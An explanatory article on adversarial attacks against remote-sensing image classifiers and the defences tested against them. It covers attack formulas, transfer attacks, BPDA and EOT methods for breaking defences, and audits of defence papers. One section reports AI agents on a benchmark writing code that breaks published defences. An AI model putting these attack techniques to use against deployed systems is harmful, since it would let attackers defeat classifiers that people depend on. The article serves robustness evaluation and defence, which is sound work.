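# Defences against adversarial examples in remote-sensing AI

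## What attacks does remote-sensing AI face?

Remote sensing means observing the Earth's surface from satellites, aircraft or drones. The sensors include ordinary cameras, radar, multispectral instruments that record light in several bands, and hyperspectral instruments that record it in hundreds. They produce far more imagery than people could look through, so neural networks are used to analyse much of it.

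An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers described the effect in ordinary photographs in 2013. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018), Czaja, Fendley and colleagues published what they believed to be the first study of it in visible-light satellite imagery. Many attacks and defences have followed, and a defence that stops one attacker may not stop another.

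### What the models do

Most of the research concerns scene classification, where a model gives a whole image one label, such as "airport" or "farmland". Object detectors draw a box around each aircraft, ship or storage tank and give each box a confidence score. Segmentation models label every pixel, for instance as road, roof or tree. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images from reflected radio waves and works at night and through cloud. It is commonly used for military target recognition, where a model names the type of vehicle in a small radar image. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) lists non-military uses of remote-sensing AI such as wildfire detection, poverty estimation and the detection of refugee camps.

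Studies in this field often use three datasets. UC Merced (UCM) holds 2,100 aerial scenes from the US Geological Survey, 100 for each of 21 kinds of land use, at 256 by 256 pixels and 0.3 metres per pixel. The Aerial Image Dataset (AID) holds 10,000 Google Earth images of 600 by 600 pixels in 30 classes. MSTAR, a US military collection from the 1990s, holds radar images of ground vehicles. Researchers usually use ten of its vehicle types, training on images from one viewing angle and testing on images from another only two degrees away. Researchers who train on half of UCM have only 1,050 images left for testing, so a lead of one percentage point amounts to about ten images.

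### How to compute an attack

Training a model means adjusting its weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker raises the same number by adjusting the image and leaving the weights alone. In the definition that Xu and colleagues give, the attacker takes an image x with true label y and looks for the perturbation δ that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, subject to a limit:

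‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. It usually caps the change to any single value in the image, typically at 8/255 of the brightness range. Other versions cap the overall size of the change or the number of values changed. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong label the attacker chose.

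Such small changes are enough because an image contains so many values. A 256 by 256 colour image holds 196,608 numbers. Suppose a model multiplies each number by either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results to get a score. An attacker who moves every number by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 196,608 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 6.2. If the score is the log-odds that the image shows an airport, the model goes from 95% sure to about 4%. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically shift the score by about 0.014.

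The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, applies this recipe to a real network:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)))

Here x′ is the attacked image. The gradient ∇L holds the slope of the loss for each value in the image, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, ε sets the size of the step, and "clip" keeps the result within the range of valid brightness. For the linear score above, no attack within the budget can do better. But a deep network is not linear, so the slope at the starting image predicts the loss poorly after a short distance.

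Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing the slope again after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is usually smaller than ε, and "Proj" brings the result back within the budget and the valid range. Iterated FGSM (I-FGSM) is nearly the same attack. In one common version, the attacker divides the budget equally among the steps, so the total change cannot exceed it.

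The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. Rather than doing the most damage within a fixed budget, the attacker looks for the smallest change that does the job. Remote-sensing papers commonly write it as:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ − μ · L(x′, y)

The first term is the distance from the original image, the second rewards a wrong answer, and μ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) report in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* that attacks that use up a fixed budget cause errors more reliably, while attacks that minimise distance are harder to see.

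Attacks that take many steps are much stronger than one-step attacks such as FGSM, so a defence tested only against FGSM has been tested against a weak attack. In *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023) attacked an undefended ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the UCM dataset. Its accuracy was 96.38% on clean images, 33.9% after FGSM, and zero after either iterated FGSM or Carlini-Wagner.

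### What the attacker knows

All these attacks use the model's gradients, so they assume a white-box attacker, who has full access to the architecture and weights. A white-box attacker also knows any defence the model has and can design an adaptive attack against the whole system. A grey-box attacker knows only part of this, for instance the classifier but not the defence in front of it. A black-box attacker knows none of it.

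A black-box attacker has two main options. One is to query the model with a very large number of slightly different images and estimate the gradient from its outputs. The other is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, uses full knowledge of that model to craft adversarial images, and submits them to the real target. Transfer attacks work because networks with different architectures often make the same mistakes, but plain FGSM transfers poorly.

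In *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) designed two transfer attacks for overhead images. The attacks are based on the observation that different networks compute similar features in their early layers, where fine spatial detail survives, but different features in later layers. A perturbation that corrupts the early features should therefore transfer better to other networks than one fitted to the substitute network's output.

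Mixup-Attack and Mixcut-Attack both start from a virtual image that belongs to no class. Mixup-Attack creates it by averaging ten images from ten categories, and Mixcut-Attack by stacking ten horizontal strips, one from each image. The attacker then alters the image under attack so that its features, taken from the first pooling layer of a substitute model, move towards those of the virtual image. A second loss term, with a very small weight, pushes the substitute model's prediction away from the true label. The attacker repeats this for five steps, carrying over some momentum from earlier steps.

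The table shows the share of attacks on AID that succeeded when the attacker used ResNet18 as the substitute and had not seen the target network.

| Target network | FGSM | I-FGSM | Mixup-Attack | Mixcut-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22.52% | 47.80% | 81.70% | 81.74% |
| Inception-v3 | 38.58% | 56.40% | 77.00% | 76.52% |
| DenseNet121 | 31.68% | 75.92% | 84.86% | 89.84% |
| RegNetX-16GF | 22.74% | 60.48% | 87.04% | 86.66% |

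I-FGSM is the fair comparison because it also takes five steps, whereas FGSM takes a single step of the same size. Iteration alone accounts for most of the gain against DenseNet121, but the early-feature trick matters much more against AlexNet, an older and quite different design. Xu and Ghamisi call the resulting images "universal" because they fool many networks. Elsewhere in the literature, the word often refers to a single perturbation that works on many images.

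Transfer attacks have since improved. In *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) blend only random rectangles of other images into the attacked image, which leaves more of the scene intact. They also smooth the perturbation, because fine-grained noise tends to work on one network but not on others. On MTARSI, a set of 9,589 images of 20 aircraft types, attacks made on a ResNet-34 fooled the other networks 90.4% of the time on average, using 30 steps and changing pixel values by at most 16 brightness levels. The test favours the attacker because all the networks were convolutional and learned from the same training images, so the attacker in effect had the victim's data. Mei and colleagues found that perturbations transfer badly between convolutional networks and transformers, a newer design that processes an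 image as a sequence of tiles.

### Where the attacker can get in

*Responsible AI for Earth Observation* (Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes made to the data before it reaches the model from changes that enter while the sensor is forming the image. In practice, the first kind divides further, because a satellite image passes through a lot of software before classification.

An attacker has the finest control when altering the finished image file. All the attacks above are of this kind, since they set every pixel value exactly. The attacker needs write access, which an insider at the archive, an intruder or a company that resells the imagery would have. A stranger could also supply altered images if the model draws on a collection that anyone can contribute to.

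Further upstream, software in the processing chain corrects the geometry, compresses the data, cuts scenes into tiles, and merges coarse colour bands with a sharper black-and-white image (pan-sharpening). Ground-station staff and the software's suppliers have access to this stage. A faint pattern added here must survive any later resampling and compression. A processing step can also be the means of attack, and Mei and colleagues include attacks that work through pan-sharpening among the known attacks on aerial detectors.

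The third place is the scene on the ground, where the attacker needs no access to any computer. A landowner can paint a roof, and a military unit can cover a vehicle or lay out a printed patch, but these changes are less precise. Czaja and colleagues described the obstacles in 2018. The satellite's viewpoint varies, and haze and sunlight change the colours. A single image from the IKONOS satellite can span 11.3 kilometres, so the attacker can't subtly alter every pixel and can only change a few small areas. The satellite also returns, usually within days, and by then crops may have grown or snow may have fallen. They therefore looked for one pattern that would lower the model's accuracy across a series of images of the same place, by adding up the loss over all of them. They ran the experiments digitally and never built the pattern.

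Attackers working on the ground can alter photographs most easily, because paint and print control colour directly. In multispectral and hyperspectral images, each material has a characteristic signature across the bands. Czaja and colleagues point out that an attacker may not be able to give a pixel an arbitrary signature, since only mixtures of real materials are available. An attacker who edits the image file does not face this restriction, and the extra bands provide more values to change. Xu and colleagues consider the threat to hyperspectral classifiers more serious than the threat to ordinary ones, because the data have so many dimensions and labelled examples are scarce. In their example, a perturbation of ε = 0.04 left a hyperspectral classifier with an overall accuracy of 35.01%.

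A radar pixel records how strongly a spot on the ground reflects radio waves back to the sensor, so colour is irrelevant, and an attacker on the ground would have to change shapes or materials, or set out reflectors. However, radar images may be easier than optical images to attack digitally. Xu and colleagues report that adversarial examples made on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images tend to transfer between models better than those made on optical images. The models' wrong answers also cluster in a few classes.

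### How far undefended models fall

The broadest measurement is the 2023 benchmark by Mei and colleagues. They trained 23 undefended classifiers on AID, from small networks for mobile devices to large transformers, and attacked each one both directly and with adversarial examples made against the others. Under white-box AutoAttack, which runs several strong attacks in turn, every classifier's accuracy fell below 0.05%. FGSM reduced accuracy less. Most classifiers stayed above 50% at the smallest of three perturbation budgets, but most fell below 30% as the budget grew.

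Black-box attacks did much less damage. FGSM and Carlini-Wagner images made on one classifier were nearly harmless to another. The strongest attack in both the white-box and black-box settings was a version of iterated FGSM with momentum. Transformers held up better than convolutional networks, especially against transferred images, but the most robust model depended on the attack. It was a transformer against Carlini-Wagner and a convolutional network, ResNeXt-50, against ten-step PGD, so choosing a more robust architecture is no substitute for a defence.

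In the same benchmark, Mei and colleagues attacked 20 object detectors with patches, including printed ones in a 1:400 scale model of a scene with aircraft. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the strongest patch left ten of the 20 unable to recognise any aircraft.

Those results are now three years old, and the newest attacks no longer look like noise. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds artificial fog to images. The attack generates a smooth random texture at six scales, blends it over the image in white, and then uses the model's gradient to reshape the fog until the model outputs the attacker's chosen label. It succeeded on 97.67% of UCM images and 99.93% of images from NWPU, another scene dataset. The rate on NWPU was as high as 83.74% against networks whose internals the attacker could not use. That last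 figure is striking because Xu and colleagues had called the transfer of targeted attacks an open problem four years earlier. These rates are only loosely comparable with the earlier ones, though. The fog changes an image far more visibly than a budget of 8/255 would allow, and it exists only in the image file. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) still lists reliable accuracy under attack as an open challenge.

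### The four families of defence

Yu and colleagues and Ghamisi and colleagues sort the defences in the same way, which is unsurprising because Weikang Yu and Pedram Ghamisi worked on both papers. Adversarial training trains the model on attacked images, with new ones generated throughout training. Randomisation adds chance to the input or the model at test time, so that a fixed perturbation loses its effect. Detection flags inputs that look attacked, so that the system can reject them or send them to a person. Adversarial purification uses a separate model to restore each image before it reaches the classifier. These categories can overlap. The purifier that Yu and colleagues built first adds random noise to mask the perturbation, much as a randomised defence would, and then removes both the noise and the perturbation.

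## How is a defence tested against an attacker who knows it?

A model's measured accuracy under attack depends on how good the attack was. If an attack fools the model on 40% of the test images, its robust accuracy is at most 60%, since a better attack might fool it on more. A score against a fixed list of attacks is therefore only an upper bound, and the true figure may be far lower. Testing on random inputs doesn't lower the bound much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random inputs have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but an attacker searches for failures deliberately and needs only one.

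Another weakness of a fixed list is that researchers tuned FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on the models they had at the time. These attacks may fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as a badly chosen step size. The proper test is an adaptive attack, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* as one designed after the defender has fully specified the defence. The attacker may use any knowledge of the defence, and may adapt the attack again if the defender changes anything.

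Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows the method, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. Assuming that the attacker knows the defence suits remote sensing, where an insider or a software supplier could easily learn which one is running.

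### Gradient masking

Gradient-based attacks use the gradient of the model's loss to find adversarial examples. A defence causes gradient masking when the gradient at the image no longer leads to adversarial examples, even though they still exist. The model then looks robust against attacks that rely on this gradient, but other attacks can still fool it.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, gives an example from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The accuracy of a model trained on FGSM images with a budget of 16/255 rose from 71% on clean images to 77% under an FGSM attack at 8/255 and 88.5% under one at 16/255. Under PGD, its accuracy was zero at both budgets. When Gomes plotted the loss of such models along the direction of the slope, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell again, so a single large step overshoots the peak.

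That model learned the masking unintentionally during training. In other cases the masking results directly from the defence's design. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and trace it to three causes: operations such as rounding that have no usable slope, randomness that changes the slope on every run, and long chains of computation in which the slope shrinks to nothing or explodes. For long chains, the attacker can sometimes search over a different set of variables, chosen so that the images they produce pass through the chain unchanged. Attackers have one standard tool for getting around rounding and another for randomness.

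### BPDA: when a step has no slope

In neural-network software, a forward pass runs the image through the system to get a score, and a backward pass calculates the slope of that score with respect to each value in the image. If one step has no usable slope, as with rounding or JPEG compression, the backward pass can't calculate useful slopes for anything before that step.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) repairs this. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that does roughly the same thing. Many defences clean an image and return something very close to it, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, then

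∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Suppose a defence rounds a single pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 16, and the model's score is 104 minus the rounded value, with a positive score meaning class A. At a brightness of 100, the rounded value is 96 and the score is 8. Changing the brightness to 99 or 101 doesn't change the score, so the true gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel as it is.

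The BPDA attacker treats rounding as the identity and gets a slope of −1, so raising the brightness should lower the score. A step of two levels takes the pixel to 102, where the score is still 8. An attacker relying on the true gradient would see no progress, but the BPDA attacker keeps raising the brightness. Once the pixel passes 104, the midpoint between 96 and 112, the rounded value jumps to 112. At 108, the limit of the 8/255 budget, the score is −8 and the class has flipped.

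Without the defence, the score would have been 104 minus the brightness, and the class would also have flipped at 104. Rounding therefore removed the slope without making this pixel harder to attack.

The attacker has to keep the real defence in the forward pass. Suppose the score is 100 minus the rounded pixel value, and the pixel starts at 98. An attacker who ignored rounding would stop at 101, believing the score was −1, but the system would round 101 to 96 and output 4. An attacker who runs the real forward pass sees the score of 4 and continues past 104. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement in both passes made the attack either useless or many times weaker.

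They used the identity function against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which rounds values much like the example does. BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step goes in a slightly wrong direction.

### EOT: when a step is random

Some defences resize the image by a random amount, add noise or switch off random parts of the network. Each run then gives a different slope, so expectation over transformation (EOT) has the attacker aim at the average behaviour instead. In the form that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, it is:

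∇ₓ Eᵣ[fᵣ(x)] = Eᵣ[∇ₓ fᵣ(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x), for i = 1 to n

Here r stands for the defence's random choices, fᵣ is the model's output under those choices, and E is the average over all of them. The equality means that the slope of the average is the average of the slopes. The attacker can't try every possible choice, so the last part estimates the average from n independent draws, r₁ to rₙ. The chance error shrinks with the square root of n, so using 20 draws instead of one cuts it by a factor of about 4.5. An attack of 100 steps with 20 draws each takes 2,000 gradient calculations per image.

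Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) against a defence that randomly rescales an image and pads it with zeros. Its designers had tested it against a small fixed set of padding patterns, under which the model kept 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials. Another defence randomly switches off neurons, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, using a longer attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step.

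An attacker can easily combine the two tools against a defence that is random and has no usable gradient, by averaging BPDA gradients over many random draws. This attack broke a defence that rebuilds an image from small patches of clean photographs.

### The audits of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues audited nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted in 2018. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They completely broke six of those seven and partly broke the other.

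One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, somewhat like the column in a thermometer. Combined with adversarial training, it had scored 80% on CIFAR-10 against its designers' own white-box attack. BPDA reduced that to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone. The designers' paper had already reported that images transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%, which was a warning because an attacker who knows less about the model should not do better than a white-box attack.

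The two defences that withstood the attacks both used adversarial training. The standard version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and the auditors could not reduce its accuracy below what its designers had claimed.

Designers responded by running adaptive attacks on their own defences. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team took thirteen recent defences from three top conferences, almost all of which had already faced adaptive attacks, and circumvented every one. Most gave no more protection than an ordinary baseline model. The team contacted the designers of all thirteen, and those of twelve agreed that the attacks worked.

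Breaking these defences required no new techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without asking what would break theirs. Many had also made their attacks too complicated, while the successful attacks were always simpler and stayed close to plain gradient descent. Some designers made the subtler mistake of maximising a loss that could reach its highest value without the model making any error, so even a perfect search would have failed. Several had added their defence to adversarial training and ended up with less robustness than adversarial training gives by itself, because the model had trained against an attack that rarely found adversarial examples.

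Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used to estimate how often defences fail. Both audits also used mainly photographs, not satellite or radar images, so their accuracy figures do not carry over to remote sensing. The same kinds of failure probably do, because gradient masking comes from the network and the defence, and using overhead images does not prevent it.

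### AutoAttack and its blind spots

A good adaptive attack takes an expert days or weeks, so many researchers want a standard automatic test. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

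Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts PGD's step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

The two versions differ in the loss they follow. The usual choice, cross-entropy, has a weakness. When a model is extremely confident, the loss is so flat that the computer rounds its slope to zero, and a defender can bring this about just by multiplying all the model's scores by a large number. Croce and Hein therefore added the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the raw class scores:

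DLR = −(score of true class − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the true class has the 10, DLR is −4/8 = −0.5. If the defender multiplies every score by 100, DLR is −400/800, which is also −0.5, so the attacker still has a slope to follow.

The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the class, and Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. The table shows how badly each attack can fail when used alone. For the model on which each attack did worst, the last column shows how much higher the accuracy was after that attack than after the best of the four.

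| Attack | Uses gradients? | Settings | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Yes | 100 steps | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | Yes | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong classes | Under 12 points |
| FAB | Yes | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong classes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | No | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-randomised models from published defence papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. For randomised defences, they used a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients at each step, as in expectation over transformation (EOT).

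AutoAttack was proposed as a minimum test, and later work supports treating it as one. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) retested nearly 50 defended models with an attack that learns good starting points for each model and stops early on images it is unlikely to fool. They found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack had for every model, using about a tenth of the steps.

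AutoAttack's deeper limitation is that it is not tailored to how a defence is built. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) showed how much this can matter in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser on attacked images for at most one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate. Every part had a well-defined gradient, and the denoiser even had a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients pass through a network. Such models typically kept 80% to 90% accuracy under standard PGD, although an attacker could break them completely.

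The denoiser barely changed the image, so the attacker could leave it out of the gradient calculation, as in BPDA. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The "random trio" is a set of three defended models from which the system picks one at random each time.

| Model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no defence | 91% | 0% | not run | 1% | not run |
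| ResNet-18 with denoiser | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| Random trio with denoisers | 91% | 89% | 70% (with Square Attack added) | 74% | 3% |

Square Attack exposes the trick in the single model, so full AutoAttack would have caught it. The random trio withstands every attack except BPDA. Square Attack compares scores before and after each change to the image, but when the model also keeps changing, some of the difference is due to chance. AutoAttack's version for randomised models omits Square Attack, and the software's only sign of a problem is a warning that is easy to miss. With a classifier that had undergone mild adversarial training, the trio scored 90.8% under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

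Randomness alone did not cause AutoAttack to fail, since AutoAttack worked well when Boytsov and colleagues mixed three different architectures without denoisers. It failed when gradient masking stopped its gradient-based attacks and randomness stopped the one that doesn't need gradients. This matters for remote sensing because some purifiers there also put a random step in front of a fixed classifier.

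### Can AI agents write the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Some of the same researchers later began measuring how far this was still true with *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 working defences from real research code and 24 that Google researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. An AI agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that attacks the images within a perturbation budget, usually 8/255. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the attacked images is less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

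In the March 2025 version, the best agent on real code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%). By July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, while the strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87% respectively.

Most of the March failures came before any attack began. The agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and completed a one-step attack on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Better models should be able to solve these programming problems. But an adaptive attack also requires finding a fix when a defence gives a gradient that is useless for the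 attack, and the agents never did this.

These scores are now well over a year old and much stronger models have appeared since, so they are best read as a lower bound. In the neighbouring field of attacks on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised new algorithms that significantly outperformed more than 30 existing ones. In March 2025, an attempt on one image defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees, so cost is hardly an obstacle. Defenders can no longer count on attackers lacking expertise, and research teams have little excuse for not trying an agent on their own defences before publishing.

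### Reading a defence paper

Carlini and colleagues wrote a long checklist in 2019 but warned that an ineffective defence could still pass every check. Asking four questions is enough to find most of the failures described above.

1. Was the defence in the attack loop? The attacker should have computed gradients through the whole system, using BPDA or EOT where necessary. Some papers say "white-box" for what is really a grey-box test, with the defence left out of the attack.
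2. Did the attacker use enough steps and random draws? Doubling the number of steps should make no difference to the result. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. For a random defence, the paper should state how many draws the attacker averaged at each step, and one is too few.
3. Did anyone try a gradient-free attack? It should do worse than the gradient attack, and if it does better, the gradients are probably masked. Surviving it is weak evidence for a random defence, as the trio of denoisers shows.
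4. Does accuracy reach zero at a large budget? An attacker who may change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any image a uniform grey. A model with UCM's 21 classes could then do no better than guess, which gives about 5%, and a competent attack should bring it to zero. If accuracy levels off well above that, the attack is failing and the scores at small budgets mean little.

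## What does adversarial training protect, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training means training a model on freshly attacked images. It makes the model harder to fool with the kind of change it trained on, but usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Both defences that withstood the 2018 audit by Athalye and colleagues included adversarial training, and it has been the usual baseline for new defences since.

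### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the loss L low on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, the outer minimum is the defender's, and E is the average over all training images x and their labels y. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between approximate solutions to the two. *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains radar classifiers this way, and one step of its training goes as follows.

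1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image with ten steps of PGD against the model's current weights, changing each pixel by 2/255 per step and by at most 8/255 in total.
3. Run the attacked images through the model and compute the loss against the true labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then discard the attacked images.

The attacked images must be discarded once the model's weights change, because they were designed to fool the old weights. A model trained on the same attacked images throughout could learn to handle that particular noise but remain vulnerable to new attacks.

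A linear model shows what this does to the weights. Suppose the model multiplies each value in the image by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, and call the distance by which the total falls on the correct side of zero the margin. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction leaves

attacked margin = clean margin − ε · Σ|wᵢ|

Under adversarial training, each weight in a linear classifier must add more to the margin than the attacker can take away. Suppose one pixel averages three brightness levels above the midpoint in images of airports and three below it in images of farmland. For each unit of weight, that pixel adds three to the average margin, but an attacker who can change it by eight levels subtracts eight. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight towards zero, even though thousands of such weak clues could together be very useful on clean images. It also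 pushes deep networks, which are not linear, to ignore weak clues, which is one reason they lose accuracy on clean images.

### TRADES

The objective above contains no clean images at all. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and others proposed in 2019, puts them back and lets the designer choose how much they count:

min over θ of E[ L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one and is zero when they are the same. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

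Two candidate models for a two-class problem illustrate the effect of β. Model A gives the true class a probability of 98% on the clean image and 80% under attack, while model B gives it 88% and 82%. At β = 0.5, the total loss is about 0.10 for A and 0.13 for B, so training favours A, which is more accurate on clean images. At β = 6, the losses are about 0.94 for A and 0.21 for B, so training favours B.

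The true label y appears only in the first term, so unlabelled images can still contribute to the second. That could help in remote sensing, where most archived imagery is unlabelled. Xu and colleagues describe a related method that extends the training set through self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled images.

### The computing bill

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. An attack of k steps adds k more of each, so adversarial training with ten steps takes about 11 times as much computation, and 100 passes through the dataset take as long as 1,100 ordinary ones. TRADES needs a further forward pass for the clean images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses ten attack steps for both standard adversarial training and TRADES.

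Using fewer attack steps in adversarial training reduces computation, but it can also reduce robustness. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, compared five-step PGD training with one-step FGSM training, which needs about a third of the computation. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, FGSM training scored 15 percentage points lower than PGD training on Pavia, a hyperspectral scene of an Italian university, 13 lower on Houston and 23 lower on Washington DC.

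All of this extra computation happens during training. Once deployed, an adversarially trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. But as Wickramasinghe and colleagues point out, adversarial training often needs a wider or deeper network to work well, which is harder to run on a satellite.

### Results on optical scenes

Adversarial training is easier to test than a defence that adds a separate filter, because the defence is in the network's weights. A plain white-box attack such as PGD therefore counts as adaptive, provided that the attacker computes it on the defended weights and makes it strong enough. Several of the remote-sensing studies use attacks that are too weak, and some add extra components that, like a filter, an attacker must also get past.

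Yonghao Xu and others were the first to try adversarial training on overhead scenes. It made the networks much harder to fool, but Xu and colleagues note in their later review that the evaluation tested them only against FGSM. This is a serious gap, because a network trained on FGSM images can do well under FGSM and still fail completely under PGD, as Gomes found with one such network. The first study's gains may well have been real, but FGSM results alone can't confirm that.

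*Reconstruction-Assisted and Distance-Optimized Adversarial Training* (2023) introduces RDAT, which adapts adversarial training to two features of overhead images. Different classes often look alike, so RDAT pushes them further apart during training and puts more weight on content the network has not yet learned well. Objects also vary greatly in size, so a second network, which combines a transformer with filters at several scales, removes the perturbation from attacked images to give the classifier better training samples. According to the abstract, RDAT resisted "multiple adversarial attacks" on UCM and AID and beat other defences, but the abstract doesn't name the attacks or mention an adaptive one. If the second network also runs at test time, a proper test has to compute gradients through it.

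In *Robust Representation Learning Based on Deep Mutual Information for Scene Classification*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) treat clean and attacked images as two domains, like photographs from two different cameras. Their network has an encoder, which turns each image into a list of features, and a discriminator, which predicts from those features whether the image was attacked. Training rewards the encoder when the discriminator is wrong. The method doesn't need labels for the attacked images.

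An encoder could fool the discriminator by discarding nearly everything in the image. To prevent this, the method also rewards mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another, between the encoder's final output and the fine detail in its first layer. Removing this reward lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.8 points on RSSCN7, a set of 2,800 scenes in seven classes. The method still shows the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. As Li and colleagues gave the discriminator more weight, robust accuracy on RSSCN7 rose from 81.3% to 83.7% and clean accuracy fell.

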